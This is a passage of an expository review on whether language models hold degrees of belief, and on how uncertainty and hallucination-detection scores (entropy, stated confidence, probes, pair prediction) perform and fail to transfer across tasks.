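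One candidate for a model's credence, or degree of belief, is token probability. On this view, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 75% when asked whether Fincher directed a particular film has a credence of 75% that he did. But credences are about propositions, and several tokens can affirm the same proposition, including "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of these tokens and dividing by the total for all the yes and no words leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

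Token probabilities can also reflect a choice about what to write. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name one princess in *Frozen* need not believe that Elsa is the only one. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts about chance events, such as rolling a six-sided die. All the answers were possible outcomes, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the true chances. A model could put 90% on "4" when asked to roll a fair die and still answer "one in six" when asked how likely a 4 is.

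Another candidate is the frequency of an answer among samples. That frequency depends on the temperature and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, both of which the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this distortion by sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, as in training. But for one-token answers, the frequency then converges on the token probability, so the die example counts against it too. They also note that nobody has explained why a credence should show up in these frequencies.

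The third candidate is stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) elicits it by showing a model its own answer and offering ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 10% to "Almost certain" for those above 90%. The model's choice at least refers to a proposition. Keeling and Street object that sampling makes any single report partly a matter of chance, but averaging many reports would largely solve that. It is harder to rule out that the model is imitating how people talk about being sure, which it learns from human text.

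A model's token probabilities and stated probabilities can disagree. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label was correct for a text and, separately, whether it was not correct. The two probabilities should add up to one. Over 480 pairs, the sum was off by an average of 0.29 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. The token probabilities usually added up to less than one, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both the claim and its negation. The stated probabilities added up to slightly more than one on average. The decision model Jev was off by only 0.06 on average, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14, when they should total at most one.

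### How incoherent the answers are

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that older models' judgments also often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

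Irrelevant details in the prompt increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, in some cases tenfold. Even mentioning a morning coffee had an effect, and expressing optimism or a hunch of "around 70%" had a larger one. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when the prompt asked about all 14 events together. The model can evidently give coherent answers in that case, but this doesn't show that it had consistent credences when it answered the questions separately.

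People aren't perfectly coherent either, so these results can't settle whether models have credences. It also matters whether the numbers help explain what a model does.

### Whether confidence guides choice

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

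log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where *z* is the hidden degree of belief, and α and β are constants for each prompt. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

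A model should also make the same decisions when only the description of the choice changes. Its threshold for acting should be one-third whether it is told to act above that probability, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this threshold under all three descriptions. When the choice was described as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they acted. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not on a scale that matches their stated probabilities.

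The evidence also suggests that a belief can belong to one run of a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model had produced.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's stated probabilities leave out information that affects its choices. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of illness to each of two patients but recommends treatment only for the one who turns out to be ill. If this happens regularly, the recommendations contain information about who is ill that the stated probabilities lack, so the model can't be acting on those probabilities alone.

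Other evidence is weaker. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested whether models followed misleading information in a prompt. They did so more often when their stated confidence was low. This correlation was significant in six of the eight models, but in those six it was only 0.16 to 0.23 in size. In one Claude model, confidence varied with how the instructions framed the task, not with what the model knew. A strong correlation was hard to obtain for some models. For example, one Gemini model gave the highest confidence rating 91% of the time.

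### The martingale test

Conditioning is easiest to test with data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. Probabilities for such data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the same results has the same probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

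A Bayesian with exchangeable beliefs about coin tosses must give the same forecast for the next toss as for any later one. By de Finetti's theorem, their beliefs amount to a prior over an unknown chance of heads, θ. Given θ, every future toss has the same chance of heads, so the forecast for each is the posterior mean of θ. Therefore, if the Bayesian draws the next few results from their own forecasts and updates on them, the forecast stays the same on average, which is called the martingale property.

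Suppose someone with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads has seen one head, so they forecast heads with probability 2/3. If the next toss is a head, the forecast rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, the forecast falls to 1/2. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which equals the original forecast. A model that started at 2/3 but moved to 0.9 after an imagined head and 1/2 after an imagined tail would average 0.77. Its average forecast would have risen by 0.10 although it had learned nothing about the coin.

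The property also makes it possible to recover a posterior from forecasts alone. For example, an exchangeable model could generate many long series of tosses for both the new coin and the tested one from earlier. Across series, the frequency of heads would vary from 0 to 1 for the new coin but mostly stay between 0.40 and 0.60 for the tested one.

Falck and colleagues tested older models, up to GPT-4. Given 50 results from a simulated coin, most models roughly satisfied the martingale property when they generated 25 more, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100. Most also failed clearly on numbers drawn from a bell curve. Some models' uncertainty fell more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

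The long series are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. A model could therefore fail on long series even if nearly every individual prediction were close to the Bayesian one.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test, because reordering the examples changes their predictions. They propose measuring how much this costs in log loss. If *b* is the Bayesian prediction, *q* the model's prediction for one ordering and *q̄* its average over orderings, they prove that

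average KL(*b*‖*q*) = KL(*b*‖*q̄*) + *J*

where *J* is never negative and measures the cost of using one ordering instead of the average. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 60% heads, and a model gives 50% for one ordering and 70% for the other. The average is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but a user who supplies one ordering still has an expected extra loss of about 0.02 nats.

In tests on random sequences of two symbols, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models after 256 symbols diverged from the Bayesian predictions by only 0.014 and 0.008 nats. Copying the observed frequencies would also come close after that many symbols. Short sequences better distinguish Bayesian prediction from copying, because after a single example the observed frequency of every other symbol is zero. The models still gave unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian would, and their predictions were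 closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies.

This is good evidence that the models can make approximately Bayesian forecasts for simple sequences. They don't have a single credence for the same evidence, though, since reordering it can change the number they produce. The finding is also weak evidence about factual questions, which don't have a known Bayesian answer.

### Training a model to be Bayesian

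Developers can also train a model to update like a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the model learns which flight the user preferred and can revise its view of how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

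One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the user's true choices. Another learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong because the program didn't know the user's preferences at first. The version trained on the Bayesian recommendations matched the program 84% of the time on new cases, compared with 69% for the other version and about a third for the model without either kind of training. Reordering the evidence didn't significantly change either trained version's result.

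Matching the recommendations doesn't prove that a model has the right beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the program's posterior from the models' activations, and found it more clearly in the Bayesian-trained version. They then altered the activations to insert a different belief about the user. They measured accuracy in predicting whether and how the recommendation should change, giving equal weight to cases where it should and shouldn't change. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77, while the other version scored 0.52, close to chance.

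Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the beliefs they had read from each model into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version and from 69% to 78% for the other. The Bayesian-trained version was already using its beliefs about as well as possible, and its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate beliefs. They still conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Changing its recommendations required altering many tokens and layers at once, and the evidence comes from one narrow task.

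This is the strongest case here for something like a credence inside a language model, because the quantity responds to evidence and affects choices. But finding it required training the probes on a known posterior, which developers don't have for most questions.

### Taking information away

Researchers can check whether uncertainty moves in the right direction even without a known posterior. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence was high when it received evidence that answered the question and low when the evidence was irrelevant. Irrelevant evidence wouldn't change a Bayesian's credence, so low confidence is appropriate only if confidence was already low before the evidence arrived.

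van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, removed information instead. The test used 400 questions about supplied passages and kept all, part or none of each passage. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times under each condition. Van Buuren reports that entropy rose as the passage got shorter, as it should, while confidence remained too high. "Confidence" here means the share of the most common answer among the ten samples, not what the model said about itself. It did fall, but slowly. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without the passage was 5%, while confidence was still 52%.

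Both scores come from the same ten answers. If five answers agree, confidence is 50% whether the other five agree with one another or are all different. Entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second, because it also depends on how much the other answers vary. Entropy also predicted accuracy somewhat better. With half of each passage available, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, compared with 19% for confidence.

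However, the contrast between 5% and 52% exaggerates the problem. Van Buuren chose the 148 questions partly because the model did much worse on them without the passage, and any forecaster looks overconfident on questions selected for its failures. The selection also required high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. The full sample showed a weaker version of the same general pattern.

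Entropy didn't always rise when the passage was removed. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, it said AFC stood for an Asian football body instead of the American Football Conference. A Bayesian's entropy should rise on average with less information, though it can fall in a particular case. The test is therefore useful for comparing scores across many questions, but passing it doesn't show that a score measures a degree of belief.

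### The dispute over attributing confidence

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is confident, they generally mean it literally. They can't just mean next-token probabilities, because they apply the phrase to claims about the world. They also can't mean only a useful forecast of errors, because many of them want models to report their own confidence honestly and worry that a model might merely imitate a calibrated person.

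Claims about a model's confidence can be false if they are meant literally, and Keeling and Street consider the evidence that models have credences, or degrees of belief, inconclusive. The best explanation of abilities such as describing a simulated space after moving through it might be that models have credences, or it might be that they use statistical patterns in text. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the model has a degree of belief in it. Keeling and Street add that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may be so unreliable that most claims about a model's confidence are false.

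Smolin and Wilder's results support a less demanding reading, on which talk of belief is justified when it helps people predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether models really have beliefs, and they say a sceptic could accept all their results. Interpretationist philosophers would go further, because they hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. Keeling and Street instead take a credence to be a mental state that causes behaviour, so predictive success alone wouldn't be enough for them.

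Sceptics object more generally to attributing beliefs to models. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's words have no meaning, so "I'm 75% sure" would not report anything. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) critically examine arguments of this general kind. They call people who accept at least some claims about models' mental lives inflationists, and those who are more sceptical deflationists. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. If a model has no beliefs, contradictory probabilities are a product defect, not a failure of rationality.

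The predictive reading best fits the current evidence, if it is limited to a particular model and task. A single number summarizes the decisions of some capable models well, but irrelevant remarks can make GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities inconsistent. The evidence doesn't support assuming that every model has one exact credence for every question.

### Scores without an underlying belief

A model's scores can forecast its errors even if the model has no degrees of belief. A barometer helps people predict rain without believing anything about the weather. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* allows that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. AUROC and calibration compare scores with the correctness of answers, so neither depends on whether the model has beliefs.

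Suppose token probability gives 30% for a claim and stated confidence gives 60%. If the model has a degree of belief in the claim, at least one of these scores measures it inaccurately. If the model has no such belief, there is nothing for the scores to measure accurately or inaccurately, and they can only be compared by how useful they are, which may vary by task. In that case, training a model to report its confidence honestly would amount to training it to make better forecasts.

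And no one could defend model B's low entropy on the insulin question as a correct measurement of a mistaken belief, because there would be no belief to measure.

The person using the model still has beliefs, and can treat the score as evidence about whether the answer is right.

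## Why a score that works on one task fails on another

Anyone who uses a score to judge an answer relies on how often answers with that score have been wrong before. Suppose that on a trivia test, 80% of the answers with an entropy above 1 nat were wrong. That share may be very different for medical questions, another language or a newer model. It can change because the new questions produce a different kind of uncertainty, because the new test marks answers differently, or because a trained detector has learned patterns that occur only in its training data.

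### Clear, open and vague questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared uncertainty scores on three versions of the same questions. They started with 592 questions that each had a list of accepted answers. GPT-5 rewrote them, and graduate students checked and edited the results, which left 539 sets of three:

- A clear question has one right answer. One example names three European football cups and asks which club was the first to win them all (Juventus).
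- An open question accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A vague question leaves out something essential. The football example becomes a question about "those tournaments", without naming them.

The study tested sixteen scores on five models, and GPT-5 marked the answers. A reply to a vague question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. In a sample that a person also marked, GPT-5 agreed with the person at least 98% of the time on each kind of question.

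Their measure was the prediction-rejection ratio. To calculate it, they discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the share of right answers among the rest. The ratio compares the area under this curve with two others:

ratio = (*A*score − *A*random) / (*A*best − *A*random)

*A*random is the average share of right answers left when discarding answers at random, and *A*best is the average when discarding all the wrong answers first. Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. After discarding none, one, two and three of them in that order, the share of right answers left is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.67. *A*best is 0.79 and *A*random is 0.50, so the ratio is about 0.57.

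The table gives averages over the five models. The semantic density score combines the probabilities of sampled answers with how close those answers are in meaning to the main answer.

| Score | Clear | Open | Clear and vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
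| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All sixteen scores did worse on average once the test included open or vague questions, and their ranking changed. Stated confidence ranked second on clear questions but last on open ones, so a developer who chose it for its results on clear questions would have picked a poor score for open ones.

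Open questions inflate uncertainty scores. If a model knows *N* equally good answers and gives each a probability of 1/*N*, the negative log probability of any one of them is log *N*. A model that knows ten desert animals and is asked to name one therefore scores 2.30 nats. A model that guesses blindly among ten answers to a question with one right answer gets the same score, but it is wrong 90% of the time, while the first model is never wrong. Agreement scores have the same problem because both models' samples differ equally often.

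Most of the fall on open questions came from the two most accurate models. For semantic entropy, the ratio dropped from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for Qwen 2.5 14B and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640. This fits Tomov and colleagues' suggestion that larger models know more of the right answers, so more of the spread in their answers is harmless. But accurate models also make few errors for a score to detect. GPT-4.1 got only 28 clear questions and 44 open ones wrong, so its figures are rough.

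Vague questions had the opposite effect, because the models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, which made them look confident. Uncertainty scores were typically lower for answers to vague questions than for wrong answers to clear ones. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the vague questions, and the other four models did so on less than 1%. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to give only a short answer with no extra text. Goloburda and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions could produce more requests for clarification.

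No single cutoff works for both open and vague questions. Raising the cutoff accepts more good answers to open questions but also more answers to vague ones, while lowering it rejects more good answers.

### Marking, length and pooled tests

A score's results also depend on how the test decides which answers are right. Suppose a test compares the words in each answer with the reference answer, "Paris". The reply "Paris" matches perfectly. In "The capital of France is Paris", only one word in six matches, so its overlap is 0.29 on F1, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. A test that requires at least 0.3 would mark this reply wrong.

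Long answers tend to have low sequence probabilities. If half the answers to a set of questions are short, half are long and all are right, a test that marks the long ones wrong could give sequence probability a perfect AUROC of 1. A test that judged meaning would mark every answer right, leaving no errors for the score to detect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) and Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, warn that answer length and the way a test judges correctness can make scores look better than they are.

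The choice of marker can matter much more on one dataset than on another. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* used two automatic markers on the same answers from Qwen3 14B. The model's measured accuracy was 72% and 71% on TriviaQA, but 53% and 33% on AmbigQA. The stricter marker rejected "2001", for example, when the reference was "2001 fiscal year". At least 19% of the AmbigQA answers therefore got different marks, so any uncertainty score tested against those marks would get different results depending on the marker.

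Pooling several tasks into one test can also make a score look better than it is. For example, two tasks might be the same size, with 10% of answers wrong on the first and 60% on the second. A score that gives every answer on the first task one value and every answer on the second a higher value has an AUROC of 0.77 on the combined test, but is no better than guessing on either task alone. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which trains probes on a model that reads other models' answers, reports a smaller effect of this kind. Its probe scored 0.894 on the pooled test and 0.859 when its results on the separate tasks were averaged.

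### What trained detectors learn

Probes often do very well on data like their training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.952 on a controlled set of paired examples with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Nearly all the information came from one direction in the activations, along which hallucinations and sound answers had different averages. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. They limit their claims to the paired-example setup.

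A probe that relies on one direction in a model's activations can do worse on a new task if the direction that separates right from wrong answers changes. Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal size, and the probe measures position along the line between their centres. If the clouds are just as far apart on the new task but that line has turned by 60 degrees, an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.79. If it has turned by 80 degrees, the AUROC falls to 0.61. A new probe trained on the new task would still reach 0.95.

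Tests have found that scores can perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of selected neurons and found an average AUROC of 0.783 when they were tested in the same subject area, but only 0.563 in other areas. The gap appeared in every model tested. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), probes trained on two question sets didn't transfer reliably to a third, whether they used the paper's new method or a standard linear classifier. The paper suggests that the sets differed too much in answer format and type of error.

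A test across languages shows the cause more clearly. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models to name the capitals of various places and trained small networks to detect wrong answers from the models' attention scores. Detectors trained and tested in English had an average AUROC of 0.80. In other languages, the English-trained detectors' AUROC was between 22% lower (German, about 0.62) and 35% lower (Urdu, about 0.52).

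Detectors trained on Urdu reached 0.70, and those trained on all five languages reached 0.67. The internal signals therefore contained information about errors in Urdu, but the pattern learned from English didn't capture it. The automatic marking was less accurate outside English, but that can't explain the gap, because the Urdu-trained detectors were scored with the same marking. Training on more languages helped less on multiple-choice science questions. In Bengali, the AUROC was 19% below the English figure with English-only training and still 17% below it with training in all the languages, so most of that loss was caused by something other than the training language.

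A detector's performance varies widely across kinds of text even when it doesn't have to transfer to a new dataset. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*. They trained each detector that needed it on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, one probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on tasks in which the model calls software tools but only 0.67 on summaries. P(True) scored 0.80 on mathematics and 0.50 on a multilingual reading test.

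None of the more than 500 figures in the main results is below 0.5, although many are very close to it. This would be surprising if every score had kept a fixed direction, so the benchmark may have reversed some scores to suit particular datasets. Deciding whether to reverse a score on a new task would require answers already marked right or wrong.

Scores do sometimes transfer to new settings. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six but then got wrong under a different prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Different styles of prompt caused different errors, and for any two styles, only 29% to 47% of the questions the model got wrong under at least one were wrong under both. Even so, a probe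 trained on one style usually did almost as well on another, with a difference of less than 5%. The model and the source of the questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence of transfer across prompts but not across tasks.

### Correcting for ambiguity

If open and vague questions distort uncertainty scores, an estimate of ambiguity might correct them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction* trains one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another on unambiguous ones. A classifier estimates the probability *a* that a new question is ambiguous, and the method combines the two networks' outputs:

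prediction = (1 − *a*) × unambiguous + *a* × ambiguous

A second version adjusts the predicted error directly according to *a*. One of the paper's examples asks how many levels Pac-Man has, and the paper counts both 256 and 21 as correct. The predicted chance of error was 74% with semantic entropy alone and almost zero with the second version.

For Qwen3 14B, the first version raised semantic entropy's prediction-rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The gains were smaller when the predictor already combined six uncertainty scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

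Ambiguity may not explain all of the improvement. On TriviaQA, using the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's estimates raised semantic entropy's ratio only to 0.673. For the iterative-prompting score, the estimates raised the ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels slightly lowered it. The paper suggests that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier also takes uncertainty scores as input, so its output probably contains other information about errors.

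The correction also has to learn whether ambiguity makes errors more or less likely. Qwen3 14B was right on 50% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 55% of the rest. Another dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, accepts both answers when a question is ambiguous, so the model was right on every ambiguous question. On that dataset, the second version lowered semantic entropy's ratio from 0.086 to −0.545, which is far worse than discarding answers at random. This result shows that a correction can itself fail to transfer, although the dataset has only 234 training and 100 test questions.

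Unlike an ordinary entropy score, this method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity and answers marked right or wrong. The AmbigQA and TriviaQA results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the settings were chosen on the same questions used to produce those results.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) estimates a question's ambiguity without looking at answers. The method has a language model write clarified versions of the question, groups the versions that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", three versions might refer to the American series and one to the British, which gives an entropy of 0.56.

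Some methods estimate how ambiguous a question is by having a model answer each clarified version and measuring how much the answers vary. If every interpretation has one distinct answer, this provably gives the same result as measuring the variation in the interpretations directly, so the answers add nothing. If the model gives the same answer under every interpretation because it knows only one of them, the answer-based estimate is zero even though the question is ambiguous. The estimate can also be positive for a question with just one interpretation, if the model's answers change when only the wording does.

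In tests on ordinary questions, questions about images and requests for database queries, the method's best version had an average AUROC of 0.633 for detecting ambiguity, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method. It also generated only 1/4 to 1/26 as much text. The improvement is small, and 0.633 is still weak. The method requires a model that can generate the relevant interpretations, and it doesn't estimate gaps in the answering model's knowledge. It could help with the vague football question, but it doesn't cover clear questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal.

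The ambiguity that matters may also depend on the model. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer. They tested whether existing ambiguity scores could detect how many valid answers a model had learned, and most scores performed close to chance.

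Their own method asks the model to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer those questions. It keeps the answers that the model reliably gives again. The system then abstains if no answers remain, gives the answer if one remains, and asks for clarification if several remain. This generally worked better than the alternatives they tried, but it requires running the model many times. They also point out that a model can give the same false answer every time.

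### Why a threshold may not carry over

Even if a score ranks answers equally well on two tasks, the same threshold can have very different results. By Bayes' rule, for answers with a given score,

odds of error = overall odds of error × (frequency of the score among wrong answers / frequency among right answers)

A change in either factor changes what the score means, unless both factors change and the effects cancel out. AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among right and wrong answers, so it can stay the same when the overall error rate changes.

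In Datta and colleagues' test on capitals, the models were right about 77% of the time in English and 26% in Urdu. If a detector flagged 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both languages, about 10% of the unflagged answers would be wrong in English and 52% in Urdu. In *Grounding Probes*, the probes still ranked answers well on a new question set, with results between 0.837 and 0.943, but the default threshold was even further off than before.

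The scores alone don't show whether the threshold still works on the new task. If average entropy rises, the model may be making more errors, or the questions may allow more correct answers. A distance score may show that the inputs are unfamiliar, but not that the answers are wrong. The relation between scores and errors can also change while the questions stay the same, as when instruction tuning makes a calibrated model overconfident.

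Two tasks may have identical scores but different error rates because, as Tomov and colleagues proved, *p* alone doesn't determine how far a model is from the truth. A developer therefore needs answers marked right or wrong, or some other knowledge of the questions, to tell such tasks apart.

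## What a theory of cheap scores would have to prove

Scores computed from a model's activations have the same limit as those based on *p*. Suppose a model's training data don't include which of two sisters was born first. The model would be the same whichever sister was older, so its answer and any score computed from it would be too, but the answer would be right in only one case. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the questions or outside information about the answers.

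A complete justification for a score would have five parts:

- Target: a definition of the quantity that the score estimates, such as the chance of error or the mutual information.
- Assumptions: conditions on the questions and the model that a developer can check.
- Recovery: a proof that, under those assumptions, the score's inputs determine the target.
- Error bound: a limit on how far the score can be from the target with a finite number of samples or labels.
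- Transfer: conditions under which the guarantee still holds for new questions.

The entropy theorems for questions with one right answer have several of these parts, including a target, which is log loss, and a bound. But a developer needs marked answers to the same kind of question to check that the average loss is low.

A correct theorem can leave open which kind of uncertainty is being measured. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) proves that total uncertainty equals the expected reduction from learning some variable *W* plus the average uncertainty that remains. This holds for any *W*. When *W* is the model's parameters, researchers usually call the reduction epistemic. The paper instead lets *W* be a clarification of the question and calls the reduction aleatoric.

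Their example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball. Suppose a model always names the Yankees when asked about teams and Yogi Berra when asked about players. If both readings are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 before clarification and zero afterwards, so all of it comes from ambiguity. (Their own measure also accounts for how similar the answers are.) They call whatever uncertainty remains after clarification epistemic, but a model that knew every princess in *Frozen* would still have some when asked to name one, because more than one answer is correct. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would have none.

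### Predicting pairs of answers

A prediction of 50% for each of two answers doesn't show whether both are right or the model doesn't know which one is. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, address this by changing the training data. The model sees each question with two independent answers from the process it is learning to imitate, such as two people's replies, and learns to predict both. For answers A and B, it should then give these probabilities:

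| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that answers split 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't know which single answer is right | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first answer is A with probability 50% in both rows. But giving the model the first answer can improve its second prediction only if it hasn't already learned the right answer. Johnson and colleagues compare this to cheating in an exam, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material.

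Sampling an ordinary model twice is no substitute. Separate runs are independent, so every combination has probability 0.25 in both cases.

The amount of cheating gives an estimate of epistemic variance:

V(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × [*p*(*y* | *y*) − *p*(*y*)]

Here *p*(*y* | *y*) is the probability of *y* as the second answer when the first was also *y*. For answer A, the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 in the top row and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 in the bottom row. For the untossed coin described earlier, one head raises the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, so the estimate is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.083. The estimate equals the variance among draws from the posterior, but takes only two evaluations of one model to compute.

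Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared difference between *p* and *p\** over the inputs that the model doesn't distinguish. So *p* differs from *p\** by √(V/β) or more for at most a fraction β of those inputs. If a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for many coins, with V = 0.0005, then taking β = 0.05 gives √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1. At least 95% of the coins therefore have a chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

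They also prove a limit on hallucinations, which they define as answers with *p\** = 0. Among the answers a system chooses to give, the share of hallucinations is at most one minus the average of *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y* | *y*). This limit is zero in the top row of the table and 50% in the bottom one, which is how often a guess between A and B would be wrong. However, a misconception that people often repeat doesn't count as a hallucination, because *p\** describes the process that produced the training answers and so gives the misconception a positive probability.

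A developer can check calibration with new pairs of outcomes, and for yes-or-no questions the method can also correct a badly calibrated model. With outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ coded as 0 or 1, the product (*y*₁ − *p*)(*y*₂ − *p*) has an expected value of (*p\** − *p*)². If *p* is 0.5, matching outcomes give 0.25 and different ones give −0.25. The average is then zero when every question is an even split, and 0.25 when every question has a fixed answer. Johnson and colleagues use such averages to enlarge the model's variance estimates where necessary. The resulting intervals for *p\** are valid for any model, as long as the pairs are independent and come from the same population as the new questions. This guarantee applies to a randomly chosen question but not to each question individually.

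One test of pair prediction used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people choosing each label. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the ensemble's estimate was still 0.014, but its actual error rose to 0.148. The better of two pair predictors estimated its error at 0.054 on the original version, where the actual error was 0.052, and at 0.153 on the harder version, where the actual error was 0.150.

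The method was less reliable on text. A small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, and the limit on hallucinations usually held. But for some statements the ratio *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y* | *y*) was above 1, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and in rare cases about 10,000 or more. Calibration over pairs of whole texts is much harder than calibration over pairs of labels.

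### Higher-order calibration

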